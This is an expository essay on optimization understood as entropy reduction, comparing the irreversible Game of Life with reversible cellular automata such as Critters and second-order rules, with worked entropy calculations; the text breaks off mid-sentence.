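# Irreversibility, reversible cellular automata and optimization as entropy reduction

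## What does it mean to call optimization a reduction of entropy?

Optimization, in its broadest sense, is any process that takes some part of the world from many possible starting states to one of a few favoured states. Builders can make a house from timber lying anywhere on the site, and a strong chess player can reach checkmate from many different middle games. Entropy measures how many states a thing might be in, so a process that leads from many possible states to few lowers entropy. Several writers on the theory of agents describe optimization in these terms.

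Whether such a process can happen depends on the laws of its world. Some laws erase information about the past, so different starting states can lead to the same end state. Other laws, apparently including the fundamental laws of physics, always keep different states distinct. The two kinds of law are easiest to compare in a cellular automaton, a toy universe whose complete laws may fit in a sentence or two.

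### Cellular automata and the Game of Life

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of finitely many states. At each discrete time step, the same rule determines every cell's new state from its current state and those of its neighbours. Stanisław Ulam and John von Neumann began studying these systems in the 1940s. The best-known example is the Game of Life, or Life for short, which the British mathematician John Conway devised in 1970.

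Life runs on an infinite square grid. Each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, and a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives. Every other cell is dead at the next step.

In Life, a horizontal row of three live cells on an otherwise empty grid becomes a column after one step. The two end cells die because each has only one live neighbour, and the middle cell survives because it has two. The dead cells directly above and below the middle come to life because each has three. One step later the column becomes a row again. A two-by-two block never changes, because each of its cells has three live neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two. A five-cell pattern called a glider travels diagonally across the grid. Enthusiasts have built logic gates and then whole computers out of streams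 of gliders, so Life can in principle carry out any computation. A machine in such a world is a pattern of cells, and so is whatever it works on.

A configuration assigns a state to every cell at one moment. The rule gives every configuration exactly one successor, but a configuration need not have exactly one predecessor.

### Entropy, by counting and by formula

Alex Altair (2022), in *Introduction to abstract entropy*, defines entropy as the number of bits needed to single out one state from a given set. He illustrates this with the children's game Guess Who?, in which each player tries to identify the other's card by asking yes-or-no questions. The best question rules out half of the remaining cards. Three such questions reduce eight cards to four, then two, then one, so identifying the card takes three bits.

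A system with N equally likely states has an entropy of log2 N bits, so each doubling of the number of states adds one bit. Altair also calculates the entropy of a Rubik's Cube. A thoroughly scrambled cube has an entropy of about 65 bits. A cube one turn away from solved can be in only 12 states, so its entropy is about 3.6 bits. Tidy arrangements have low entropy simply because there are few of them.

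Counting is enough only when all the states are equally likely. For the general case Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave the formula

H = −Σ p log2 p

where p is the probability of a state and the sum runs over all the states. The quantity −log2 p is the number of halvings that lead from 1 down to p. With eight equally likely states, p is 1/8 and −log2 p is 3. Each state therefore adds 3/8 to the sum, and eight of them make 3 bits, the same answer as the count.

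Now suppose, as Altair does, that the other player picks the card "Susan" with probability 1/2 and each of four other cards with probability 1/8. The formula gives 1/2 × 1 + 4 × 1/8 × 3 = 2 bits. This matches the average number of questions in the game if the guesser asks about Susan first. Half the time that one question is enough, and the other half the guesser needs two more.

Entropy here is a property of a range of possible states, not of any one state. As Altair puts it, a bit is "in" a state only in the sense that the state could have been otherwise. A single Life configuration whose every cell is known has zero entropy, however messy it looks, and so do its successors, because the rule is deterministic. To determine whether a process lowers entropy, one therefore takes a probability distribution over starting states, applies the rule to each state, and compares the entropy before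 and after. This differs from learning, since a person who looks inside a box has fewer possibilities to consider but has not changed the contents.

### Two accounts of optimization

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from an outcome that some mind or process has brought about and asks how small a target it hit. The calculation needs a preference ordering over outcomes and a way of measuring sets of outcomes, which for a finite set can be plain counting. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one reached. Divide by the number of all possible outcomes. Then take the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal:

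optimization power = log2 (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes ranked at least as high as the one reached)

If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the process reaches the fourth best, four outcomes are at least as good, so the optimization power is log2 (1,024 ÷ 4) = 8 bits. Reaching the best outcome would take 10 bits, and reaching the worst would take zero, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

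Yudkowsky uses description length to rule out preferences invented after the fact. Positing a mind with certain preferences and a certain power has to shorten the total description of what one observes, counting the bits needed to state the preferences. After 30 coin flips, a mind that wanted exactly the resulting string would seem to have exerted 30 bits of optimization. But stating that preference takes as many bits as stating the string, so positing the mind doesn't shorten the description.

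Yudkowsky also interprets the figure as a measure of surprise, meaning how improbable such a good outcome would be without an optimizer. On this reading, a high figure is strong evidence for an optimizer. A commenter on the post objected that this does not quite follow. If any optimizer that might be present would exert at least 100 bits, then an outcome of only 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection seems right, but it applies to using the number as evidence, not to the number itself. Another commenter complained that the figure does not account for the number of attempts. It also does not show whether the same process would have done equally well from a different starting point.

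That last matter is central to Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020). Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, despite perturbations along the way. The system includes both what does the optimizing and what is optimized, and Flint does not require that the two be separable. A tree counts as an optimizing system because it grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, even after being cut down to the stump, though it cannot be divided into an optimizer and a thing optimized.

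His simplest example is a short program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly correcting a guess. If someone overwrites the guess with another number while the program runs, the next correction starts moving the new number towards the same answer. Most programs would crash or print something wrong after such a change. Moving billiard balls don't meet the definition, because a nudge to one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't meet it either, because it stays in whatever new orbit it is pushed into.

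The definition also resolves a puzzle from the researcher Daniel Filan about whether a bottle cap is an optimizer. The cap doesn't qualify because the basin is no larger than the target. The water has to be in the bottle already, and a molecule that starts outside has no tendency to go in. Some other definitions would count the cap as an optimizer because it keeps water molecules inside the bottle, which is a small set of positions compared with all the places they could be.

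Flint grants that no closed system behaves as he describes forever. If a tree or a computer is sealed in a chamber, the power eventually runs out, the materials decay, and only a uniform gas is left. He does not consider this a serious problem, and suggests either assuming a power source outside the system or requiring the tendency to hold only up to some time T.

### Building a house

In one of Flint's examples, a team builds a house in a closed chamber that contains their food and beds, a power source, a blueprint and the materials. Daniel C, who works with Aram Ebtekar on the thermodynamics of algorithms, uses the same example to present optimization as entropy reduction. The distribution over arrangements of the materials is broad when they are scattered and becomes narrow once the house is finished.

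Suppose a small house is built from ten numbered beams on a site with sixteen spots, and each beam can start in any spot, even one that holds other beams. There are then 16^10 = 2^40 possible arrangements, or about a trillion. If all are equally likely, the entropy is 40 bits. The blueprint assigns a spot to each beam, but the beams come in five identical pairs, and swapping the two beams in a pair makes no difference to the house. So 2^5 = 32 arrangements count as the finished house. Once the builders are done, the beams are in one of these 32 arrangements, so the entropy is at most 5 bits, which is a reduction of at least 35 bits.

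Yudkowsky's measure also gives 35. If the owner wants the house and is indifferent to everything else, 32 of the 2^40 possible outcomes are at least as good as the one reached, and log2 (2^40 ÷ 2^5) = 35. When the target is fixed in advance like this, the result can be called "bits of steering", which is minus log2 of the fraction of possible states that hit the target.

Under Flint's definition, the basin is the set of 2^40 arrangements (with viable builders present) and the target is the set of 32. Perturbations can also be described in terms of entropy. Suppose a prowler comes at night and moves one beam to another spot. There are ten beams to choose from and fifteen other spots for each, so a known arrangement could become any of 150, which adds about 7.2 bits of uncertainty. The builders remove those bits when they put the beam back in the morning. In these terms, robustness is the ability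 to keep removing entropy as perturbations add it.

However, Yudkowsky's formula, which scores a single outcome, measures entropy reduction only if the process would have reached the target from most of the starting arrangements in the baseline. If a freak gust of wind, rather than builders, dropped every beam into its proper place, the formula would still give 35 bits. But the same wind would have scattered the beams from almost any other starting arrangement, so the entropy over all the starts would hardly have changed. If the house was already standing and the builders did nothing, the formula would also give 35 bits as long as the baseline still treated all 2^40 arrangements as equally likely, even though the process did not take many states to few. Flint would count neither case as an optimizing system, the second for the same reason as the bottle cap. When the condition does hold, both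 accounts describe a process that takes many starting states to few final ones.

### Reversible and irreversible rules

The 35 bits concern only the beams and leave out the builders, their food, the air and everything else in the chamber. The whole chamber could likewise go from many possible states to fewer only if its laws allow two different states to have the same successor.

A rule is irreversible if different states can have the same successor. It is reversible if every state has exactly one predecessor, so that anyone who knows the present state can work out the past. Here is one rule of each kind, for a world with only four states:

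```
IRREVERSIBLE                    REVERSIBLE

A --> B --> D <-- C             A --> B --> C --> D
                                ^                 |
(D stays at D)                  +-----------------+
```

If the four states are equally likely at the start, both worlds have 2 bits of entropy. Under the irreversible rule, one step leaves a quarter of the probability on B and three quarters on D, which is 0.81 bits by Shannon's formula. After another step, everything is on D and the entropy is zero. D is this world's target, and the world reaches it from every possible start, so nobody who finds the world in D can tell where it began. However, an irreversible rule does not necessarily lower entropy at every step. If the world is equally likely to start in A or D, one step takes it to B or D, and the entropy is still 1 bit.

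The reversible rule moves the four states around a circle. If all four are equally likely, they remain equally likely after each step, and the entropy stays at 2 bits. If the world is equally likely to be in A or B, then a step later it is equally likely to be in B or C, and the entropy stays at 1 bit. Each step only changes which state has which probability, so Shannon's sum always has the same terms in a different order.

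For a cellular automaton, the "states" in this definition are configurations of the whole grid. Jarkko Kari's survey *Reversible Cellular Automata* (2018) describes a reversible automaton as one whose global dynamics preserve information. A single cell can therefore go from live to dead and keep no trace of having been live, provided that the rest of the grid still determines what it was. Life is not reversible, because a grid with one live cell and an empty grid both have the empty grid as their successor.

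In a reversible world, distinct starting states always lead to distinct end states, so a large set of possible configurations of the whole world can never shrink into a smaller one. Daniel C concludes that, because the microscopic laws of physics are reversible, optimization can lower the entropy only of a part of the world. Yudkowsky described the same limit in 2008 using a switch that is set to 0 or 1, nobody knows which, when the fate of the world depends on its being at 1. An operation that forces the switch to 1 regardless of its earlier setting removes one bit of entropy from it. The second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall, requires that bit to go somewhere else, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. Yudkowsky argues that optimization is possible because people don't care about things like the photon, so they can move entropy into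 them from the things they do care about.

The same reasoning applies to the house, which involves more bits. If the laws inside the sealed chamber are reversible, two chambers that initially differed only in where the beams were lying must still differ after the builders finish. If the two houses are identical, the difference must be elsewhere in the chambers.

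## How much information does the Game of Life erase?

In Life, two different starting configurations can become identical in every cell, leaving no record of how they differed. Take a two-by-two square of cells on an otherwise empty grid. Each cell may be live or dead, so there are 16 possible starts, or 4 bits of entropy if all are equally likely. If the square has at most two live cells, the grid is empty one step later, because no live cell has the two live neighbours it needs to survive and no dead cell has the three it needs to come to life. If three cells are live, each survives because it has two live neighbours, and the fourth comes to life because it has three. If all four are live, they already form a block that doesn't change. Dead cells outside the square touch at most two of its cells, so none of them comes to life.

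```
0, 1 or 2 live cells  (11 starts)  -->  empty grid
3 or 4 live cells     ( 5 starts)  -->  two-by-two block
```

After one step, the grid is empty with probability 11/16 and holds a block with probability 5/16, so its Shannon entropy is 0.90 bits. Life has erased 3.1 of the original 4 bits. It erases nothing more after that, since neither an empty grid nor a block ever changes.

Life can also erase information in the middle of a crowded grid. If two grids differ only in the centre cell of a five-by-five patch, and the patch's other cells are all dead, the grids have the same successor, whatever lies outside the patch. Where the centre cell is live, it dies because it has no live neighbours, and the eight cells around it stay dead because each has only one. Cells farther out are unaffected because the centre cell isn't their neighbour.

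On a finite grid, this also means that some configurations have no predecessor, because if two configurations share a successor, there are fewer successors than configurations. Life enthusiasts call a configuration with no predecessor a Garden of Eden, since it can occur only as a starting state.

The patches prove that Life erases information, but they are a poor way to measure how much. A 100-by-100 grid whose opposite edges join, giving every cell eight neighbours, has 2^10,000 configurations and therefore 10,000 bits of entropy if all are equally likely. The grid divides into 400 five-by-five patches, each with 2^25 possible patterns, two of which are interchangeable. The configurations therefore have at most (2^25 − 1)^400 different successors, so the guaranteed loss is less than 0.00002 bits. The density of live cells gives a much better bound.

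### One step from a random grid

If every configuration is equally likely, each cell is live with probability 1/2, independently of the others. A cell will be live after one step if exactly three of its neighbours are live now, or if exactly two are and the cell itself is live. The eight neighbours can form 256 patterns, of which 56 have three live cells and 28 have two. The probability of being live after one step is therefore

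56/256 + 1/2 × 28/256 = 70/256 ≈ 0.273

A cell that is live with this probability has an entropy of

−0.273 log2 0.273 − 0.727 log2 0.727 ≈ 0.846 bits

Each cell had 1 bit of information before the step. The 10,000 cells together can have at most 8,464 bits after it, so Life has erased at least 1,536 bits.

The loss may be larger, because the sum of the single-cell entropies can overstate the entropy of the whole grid but never understate it. If two cells tend to match, knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other, and the sum counts the shared part twice. The two-by-two square is an extreme case, because after one step its four cells are always all live or all dead. Each cell is live with probability 5/16 and has 0.90 bits of entropy, so the sum is 3.6 bits, but the whole square has only 0.90 bits.

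Adjacent cells on the large grid also match more often than independent cells would, because they share some of their neighbours. Counting cells in pairs takes part of this into account. The next states of two adjacent cells depend on the twelve cells of a three-by-four patch, which can form 4,096 patterns. Both cells are live at the next step in 417 of these patterns, only the left in 703, only the right in another 703, and neither in 2,273. Shannon's formula gives 1.680 bits for the pair, or 0.840 for each cell, which raises the guaranteed loss to 1,600 bits. Merging the pairs into larger groups could only raise it further.

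A reversible rule on the same grid would keep all configurations equally likely, so the density would stay at exactly one half. If the density drifts away from one half, the rule must be erasing information. McCrum and Kee (2024), in *Conway's Game of Life as an Analogue to a Habitable World*, tested 100 other rules, picked at random from the 2^18 rules under which a cell's next state depends only on its own state and its number of live neighbours. Most of these also moved away from one half, so by this test erasure is common among rules of this kind, though Life settled at an unusually low density.

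### After the grid settles

Later steps can erase more information but cannot restore any, because a deterministic rule never turns one configuration into two. In *Density decay and growth of correlations in the Game of Life* (2018), Cornu and Hilhorst simulated the game on wrapped grids of up to 512 by 512 cells. They started each grid at random with 30% of its cells live and ran it until only small, separate objects remained, each static or oscillating. They averaged the final density of live cells over tens of thousands of grids and extrapolated to an infinite grid, which gave an estimate of 0.02872 ± 0.00001.

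A half-full start leads to the same settled density. Cornu and Hilhorst cite earlier simulations in which the settled density was the same for all starting densities from about 0.15 to 0.75. It does depend on the starting density when the grid begins very sparse. The 1998 lecture notes *Cellular Automata* plot the two densities against each other and find a transition at a starting density of about 0.05. The notes also cite simulations by Gibbs and Stauffer, on grids of up to 40 billion cells, which confirm that the settled density does not shrink to zero as the grid grows.

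At a density of 0.02872, each cell has an entropy of 0.188 bits. A half-full random grid therefore loses at least 0.81 bits per cell by the time it settles. On a 512-by-512 grid, at most about 49,300 of the original 262,144 bits remain.

The true remainder is probably much smaller, because the live cells are no longer scattered independently. Most of the objects belong to about a dozen types, each two to five cells across. If all of them were two-by-two blocks, for example, the positions of the blocks' top left cells would determine the whole grid. Only about one cell in 139 would be a top left cell, so at most 0.06 bits per cell would remain. Real settled grids contain other objects too, so 0.06 is not a bound for them, but it gives a rough idea of how much too high the single-cell figure is.

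### Wolfram's account of self-organization

In a 1983 article in the magazine *Los Alamos Science*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram traced the spontaneous appearance of order in cellular automata to this kind of erasure. One of his examples is a ring of twelve cells, each 0 or 1. At each step a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. Wolfram drew all 4,096 configurations as points, with an arrow from each to its successor. Many arrows lead to the same point. Other points have no arrow leading into them, so their probability drops to zero after one step.

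After many steps, only a small fraction of the configurations still occur, and Wolfram calls these the attractors. If they share some organized feature, that feature will appear no matter how disordered the starting configuration was. He concludes that self-organization is possible because the automaton is irreversible. He contrasts this with conventional thermodynamics, where the microscopic laws are reversible and two different states never lead to the same state.

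The entropy can be calculated exactly for the ring of twelve cells. Two configurations have the same successor if they are identical, or if they differ in every cell, in only the even-numbered cells or in only the odd-numbered cells. Every configuration that has a predecessor therefore has exactly four. The 4,096 equally likely configurations become 1,024 after one step and 256 after two, so the entropy falls from 12 bits to 10 and then to 8. It then stays at 8 bits because all of the remaining 256 configurations lie in cycles. A formula that Wolfram quotes also gives one sixteenth as the fraction of configurations in cycles.

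However, an irreversible rule can erase very little. By the same formula, a ring of 1,002 cells under this rule loses only 2 of its 1,002 bits. Wolfram's first illustration of self-organization uses this rule. It starts from a random row of cells, and triangular clearings appear when the successive rows are drawn one below the other. On a long ring, the loss of 2 bits can hardly explain the clearings, because each row is almost as random as the first. The triangles come from the way each row depends on the one above. So irreversibility alone does not imply that a large world becomes noticeably more orderly. For that, the loss has to grow with the size of the grid, as it does in Life. Wolfram does write that more irreversible rules are capable of more self-organization.

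### Local order without waste heat

Yudkowsky's switch, which must be set to 1 although nobody knows its current setting, has a simple counterpart in Life. Suppose three cells of a two-by-two square are live, the fourth is live or dead with equal probability, and the rest of the grid is empty. After one step, the fourth cell is live in either case. This removes one bit of uncertainty, and nothing corresponds to the photon of waste heat. The whole grid is now the same in both cases, so no search of it could reveal whether the fourth cell was originally live or dead.

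The same could in principle be true of a house. Two Life worlds that initially differed only in where the beams lay could become identical, including every cell of the builders. The 35 bits removed from the beams would not have to end up in the builders' memories, the air or anywhere else.

Physics also has irreversible laws, but they summarize more detailed behavior. In Wolfram's example, the equations for a fluid's average flow are irreversible, while the motions of its molecules are reversible. The information missing from the description of the flow is still present in the molecules. Wolfram regards cellular automata as models at the level of the flow. But Life considered as a world of its own has no level beneath its cells, so the information they lose is not kept anywhere.

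Some processes in Life don't erase their traces. A collision may send out gliders whose number and directions reveal a good deal about what collided. A machine in Life can therefore export entropy from one region to another, but it doesn't always have to.

### Permission and ability

No law forbids tidying up in Life, but that does not show that it is easy, or even possible. The debris on a settled random grid, which enthusiasts call "ash", consists of the objects that persist when left alone. To clean the grid, something has to come in from outside and remove them without making new ones.

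The problem came up in the comments on *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* (Flint, 2021), a post that asks whether a pattern in one small part of a random grid could bring the whole grid to a chosen state. One commenter, Oscar Cunningham, had fired gliders slowly at a field of ash along twenty adjacent lanes, hoping that an average collision would destroy more ash than it created, so that the gliders would cut a path. Instead the ash built up into a "stalagmite". Another commenter, JenniferRM, had tried the same thing with glider guns, which emit gliders at regular intervals, and had got the same result.

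Cunningham also pointed out some hazards. A probe that hits an unexpected object creates more debris to clear up. The ash may contain a glider gun whose output runs into an "eater", a stable object that absorbs gliders. A cleaner that removes the eater would then have a stream of gliders coming towards it.

Altair was more hopeful. He wrote that entropy "can go down universally" because Life's rule is not reversible, and he considered this a pretty good reason to believe that an ash-clearing machine is possible. JenniferRM suspected that no fully general "cleaning ray" exists. She thought a ray might work if someone first gave it details of the particular ash in its path. Clearing a given amount of ash might then require a minimum number of bits of this "cheatcode", which would be a kind of second law of thermodynamics for Life. She compared the argument to the one about Maxwell's demon,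 an imaginary being that seems to lower the entropy of a gas by sorting its fast molecules from its slow ones.

Altair is right that irreversibility removes one obstacle. In a reversible world, different configurations always stay different, so a cleaner with fixed instructions could not take many different ash fields to the same final configuration of the whole world. This argument does not apply to Life. But his inference from irreversibility to a working machine is weaker than it looks. A world could have cells with two parts, and a rule that resets the first part to 0 at every step and never changes the second. This world is irreversible, and a random start loses half its entropy in the first step, but nothing built there can tidy the second parts.

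Life is richer than that, since gliders change what they hit, but the example shows that a limit on cleaning could hold in an irreversible world. JenniferRM's limit would have to come from the details of Life's rule, such as what happens in collisions, rather than from a general counting argument. Neither commenter offered a proof.

Another commenter, Gurkenglas, proposed stirring the ash repeatedly. The machine would cover the settled area in gliders and wait for the new chaos to die down, lowering the entropy a little further in each round, and then dismantle the remaining objects one by one. The stirring could well reduce entropy without making the grid any cleaner. Entropy measures the range of possible outcomes, so if the stirring brought every ash field to the same messy configuration, the entropy would be zero. The simulations also give little reason to expect thinner ash after each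 round, since random grids settle at the same density from a wide range of starting densities.

Some evidence favours Altair's view. Dave Greene, who built a Life pattern in 2013 that makes complete copies of itself, reported "a really significant amount of progress" in the year after Flint's post. He said the technology for clearing ash was not entirely proven but looked much more likely to work than before. He expected that it would sometimes fail but might clear large areas with surprising reliability. That would be enough for most purposes, because a cleaner can greatly reduce entropy without succeeding against every arrangement of debris.

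### When a finite grid stops erasing

On a finite grid, Life eventually stops erasing information. There are finitely many configurations and each has exactly one successor, so the grid must at some point return to an earlier configuration, after which it repeats the same cycle. A configuration in a cycle may have several predecessors, but only one of them is in a cycle. Life therefore takes different configurations in cycles to different successors, as a reversible rule would, and the entropy of a probability distribution over these configurations stays constant.

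Wolfram's ring of twelve reaches this stage after two steps, with 8 bits left. Large Life grids take longer. Nearly all of the 512-by-512 grids that Cornu and Hilhorst simulated had settled by step 20,000, and almost all the oscillating objects on them repeat every two steps. An infinite grid may never enter a cycle, since a lone glider keeps moving and never returns to where it was.

Once a finite grid is in a cycle, its own updates can't reduce the number of possible configurations. A disturbance from outside can start the erasure again. If someone kills one cell of an isolated block and doesn't reveal which, there are four possibilities, or 2 bits of uncertainty. The next step restores the block and erases those 2 bits.

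## What do reversible rules look like, and what do they conserve?

The Game of Life can restore a block with one dead cell and leave no trace of which cell was dead. A reversible rule would have to preserve that information somewhere in the later state.

Reversible rules are hard to find by searching. *Invertible Cellular Automata* (Toffoli and Margolus, 1990) describes Patt's 1971 search among two-state rules on a row of cells. Patt wanted reversible rules in which a cell's next state depends on more than one cell. None exist with neighbourhoods of two or three cells. Of the 65,536 rules with four-cell neighbourhoods, eight qualified, all variants of one rule that returns every configuration to itself after two steps. Kari later proved that no general procedure can decide whether a given two-dimensional rule is reversible. Building reversible rules is much easier, and there are two standard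 ways to do it.

### Block rules

A block rule divides the grid into two-by-two blocks and updates each block as a unit, using only the cells inside it. A block has 16 possible states. If the rule sends no two of them to the same state, it permutes them, and anyone who knows a block's new state can look up the old one. The grid consists of such blocks, so its past can be worked out too.

If the blocks stayed in place, nothing could cross from one to another. The rule therefore alternates between two partitions of the grid. The second is the first moved one cell down and one cell to the right, so each of its blocks takes one cell from each of four blocks of the first. To run the rule backwards, one applies the inverse permutation and goes through the partitions in the opposite order. (A block rule becomes an ordinary cellular automaton if one treats each block of the first partition as a single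 cell with 16 states, and two steps as one.)

Critters, which Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus described in 1987, is a block rule with behavior similar to Life's. What happens to a block depends on how many live cells it has:

```
0, 1 or 4 live   every cell flips (live to dead, dead to live)
2 live           no change
3 live           every cell flips, then the block turns by 180 degrees
```

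The empty block and the full block swap. The four blocks with one live cell become the four blocks with three, and vice versa. The six blocks with two live cells stay the same. No two block states have the same result, so the rule is reversible.

Critters has a glider made of four live cells. Here it is over four steps, with # for live and a dot for dead. The cells outside the window are all dead at steps 0, 2 and 4, and all live at steps 1 and 3.

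```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4

. . . #    # # # .    # . . .    . # # #    . # . .
. . # .    # . # #    . . # .    # . # #    # . . .
. . # .    # . # #    . . # .    # . # #    # . . .
. . . #    # # # .    # . . .    . # # #    . # . .
```

In the first step, the middle four cells form one block, and the other twelve belong to blocks that extend beyond the window. The middle block has two live cells and doesn't change. Each of the other two live cells is alone in its block, so when the block flips, that cell becomes the only dead one. All the empty blocks become full.

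The second step uses the other partition, which divides the window into four corner blocks with three live cells each. Flipping leaves one live cell where the dead one was, and the half-turn moves it to the opposite corner of the block. The third step works like the first. In the fourth, the two blocks on the left have two live cells each and stay the same, while the full blocks everywhere else become empty. The glider now has its original shape, two cells further to the left.

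Running the rule backwards requires the inverse table, in which blocks with zero, three or four live cells flip, blocks with two stay the same, and blocks with one flip and turn by 180 degrees. The first update, from step 4, uses the corner blocks. The two on the left stay the same and the empty ones fill up, which gives step 3. The next update uses the partition with the middle block. That block has two live cells and stays the same, blocks with three live cells flip to leave one, and full blocks become empty, which gives step 2. In the third update, each corner block has a single live cell, so it flips and turns. A fourth update, using the partition with the middle block again, restores the start.

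### The billiard-ball rule and the Single Rotation Rule

Margolus designed another block rule to imitate Edward Fredkin's model of computation, in which billiard balls carry signals and their collisions act as logic gates. The rule changes a block in only two cases. A single live cell moves to the opposite corner, and two live cells on one diagonal switch to the other diagonal. A lone live cell therefore travels diagonally across the grid. In *Crystalline Computation*, Margolus explains that a "ball" is a pair of live cells, one following the other. Colliding balls leave on paths slightly displaced from their original ones, so a ball appears on a displaced path only if both balls were present, which is the logical operation AND. Squares of four live cells that straddle two blocks never change and can serve as mirrors or, side by side, as impenetrable walls. Balls and mirrors are enough to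 build any logic circuit. Pairs of Critters gliders can act as the balls, so Critters also supports universal computation.

The even simpler Single Rotation Rule turns a block with exactly one live cell clockwise by 90 degrees and leaves every other block unchanged. Turning such blocks anticlockwise undoes the step. *The Single Rotation rule*, the post that presented it, reports 90 kinds of spaceship (patterns that travel and regain their shape, like the glider) that emerged from random starts, compared with two in Life. The collection later grew to 205, according to *Single Rotation Spaceships (205 of them)* (dmishin, 2014). The smallest spaceships have four live cells, and one of these needs 368 steps to move two cells.

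The rule also has objects that nothing can destroy. A pattern with at least two live cells in each of its blocks, under both partitions, never changes, whatever hits it. Nothing can build such a pattern either, because a process that built it would destroy it when run backwards.

### Second-order rules

Fredkin also invented a way to turn any rule at all into a reversible one. Let F be the original rule. The new rule computes the next configuration from the present one and the one before it:

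next = F(present) − previous

If a cell has r possible states, numbered from 0 to r − 1, the subtraction is modulo r. One can rearrange the formula:

previous = F(present) − next

So two successive configurations determine the past in the same way as they determine the future. F itself need not be reversible, because running the system backward never requires inverting F. The complete state of such a world is the pair (previous, present), and each such pair has exactly one predecessor.

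With two states, the subtraction means that a cell is live at the next step if either F would make it live or it was live one step ago, but not both. If F is the Game of Life, the result may be called second-order Life. Suppose the grid was empty one step ago and now has one live cell. Life's rule would make that cell die, and the previous grid has no live cells, so the next grid is empty. The grid with the live cell is then the previous one, so the cell returns at the following step and blinks forever.

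Second-order Life does not behave much like Life. A two-by-two block stays unchanged in Life, but in second-order Life, if the block is present in two successive configurations, the subtraction cancels it, leaving the grid empty. The block then reappears for two steps, vanishes for one, and repeats this cycle.

A reversal has to start from exactly the right configuration. *Cellular automata and self-organized criticality* describes reversing a rule of this kind with one cell set wrongly. The original picture came back except in a region around the error. The error could spread by at most one cell per step, so after n steps, cells more than n away from it were still correct.

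### What Critters conserves

The lecture notes *Conserved quantities* (2026) define the simplest kind of conserved quantity as a sum over the whole grid, where each cell contributes a number that depends only on its state and dead cells contribute 0. The sum is conserved if no step changes it, whatever the configuration. If each live cell contributes 1, the sum is the number of live cells.

The billiard-ball rule and the Single Rotation Rule both conserve the number of live cells, because they only move live cells around within a block. In Critters, a block with k live cells always becomes one with 4 − k, so a finite grid of N cells with L live has N − L live cells after one step and L again after two. An infinite grid with L live cells has L dead cells after one step and L live cells again after two, as with the four cells of the glider. If we count live cells as "particles" at even steps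 and dead cells as "particles" at odd steps, as Margolus does, the number of particles never changes.

Critters also conserves a less obvious property, the parity of each diagonal of a block, meaning whether its live count is odd or even. Flipping both cells on a diagonal changes its live count from s to 2 − s, which has the same parity, and a half-turn only swaps the two cells. On the full grid, every second diagonal line in each direction passes through the blocks from corner to corner under both partitions, so the number of particles on such a line stays odd or stays even. Every cell lies on exactly one of these lines, so a lone live cell has to stay on its line, where it moves back and forth between two positions.

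### Recurrence

On a finite grid, every reversible rule eventually brings back the exact starting configuration. As in Life, some configuration must eventually occur for a second time. Consider the first time this happens. If the repeated configuration were not the starting one, it would have had a predecessor on its first occurrence and a different predecessor on its second. A reversible rule allows only one, so the first configuration to repeat is the starting one. (For a block rule one counts every second step, and for a second-order rule one counts pairs of configurations.)

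A Critters glider on a wrapped grid 100 cells wide returns to its starting position after 200 steps. Most starting configurations take far longer to recur. Margolus points out that Life, on a wrapped grid of 2,048 by 2,048 cells, typically goes through fewer than 2^14 of its 2^4,194,304 configurations before it enters a cycle. If a reversible rule visited configurations in random order without repetition, it would typically go through about half of them before returning to the first. Margolus has never seen his reversible automata complete a cycle, except on tiny grids or from very special starting configurations.

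Recurrence means that a finite reversible world eventually returns to its starting state, so no change from that state is permanent. If the beams of a house were scattered at the start, they will eventually be scattered in the same way again, though this could take an extremely long time.

### Why colliding spaceships can't vanish

In Life, two gliders can collide and leave nothing behind. In *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research*, Altair argues that this is impossible under a reversible rule, because some live cells must eventually leave the area of the collision. Margolus gives a similar argument for Critters.

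Under a reversible rule, if two spaceships arrive from far away on an otherwise empty grid and collide, the resulting pattern cannot stay inside any finite area forever. If it did, one of the area's finitely many configurations would have to occur twice, say T steps apart. Each configuration has only one predecessor, so the configurations one step before these two occurrences would also be identical, and so on back through time. The pattern would therefore have repeated every T steps in the past as well, and so would always have been inside the area, which contradicts the spaceships having come from outside it.

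The area can be arbitrarily large, and the argument also applies to a single spaceship that hits a stationary object. A reversible world of this kind therefore can't contain anything like Life's eater, which destroys a glider and then returns to its original shape. We can't tell from the argument what will leave the area or in what form.

In Critters, the conserved particle count helps determine what comes out of a collision between two gliders. The two gliders have eight particles between them, and according to Margolus the only moving objects that eight particles can form are one glider or two. So at least one glider must come out. If the collision has rotational symmetry, the rule preserves the symmetry and two gliders must come out. Conservation also rules out glider guns, since a finite pattern can't go on producing particles forever.

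### Does reversibility bring the rest of physics with it?

Altair, who recommends reversible rules to agency researchers, lists four ways Life differs from the real world. Life has no obvious conservation laws for energy or momentum, objects often disappear, most collisions destroy both objects, and the rule is not reversible. He thinks adopting a reversible rule "gives you most of the other properties".

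He is right about disappearance, as the spaceship argument proves, but few reversible block rules conserve the number of live cells. Each of the 16! (about 21 trillion) permutations of the 16 block states gives a reversible block rule. To conserve the number of live cells, a permutation must send each block to one with the same live count. One block state has no live cells, four have one, six have two, four have three and one has four, so 4! × 6! × 4! = 414,720 permutations qualify, or about one in 50 million. Another 414,720 swap each block's live and dead counts, as Critters does. Altair himself mentions that only some reversible rules conserve the number of live cells, and he links to one that doesn't.

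A reversible rule may conserve a quantity other than the number of live cells. Margolus describes a rule based on the Ising model of magnetism, which colours the grid like a checkerboard and updates the black and white cells in turn. A cell flips if exactly two of its four nearest neighbours are live. The neighbours don't change during that step, so repeating the step would undo it. A cell that flips differs from exactly two neighbours both before and after, so the total length of the boundary between live and dead regions stays constant, though the number of live cells can change.

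Second-order Life is reversible and conserves no quantity that is found by adding up a value for each cell. A cell's state consists of whether it is live or dead now and whether it was live or dead one step before. Suppose a cell that is dead at both times has value 0, and the other three states have values a (live only now), b (live only before) and c (live at both times).

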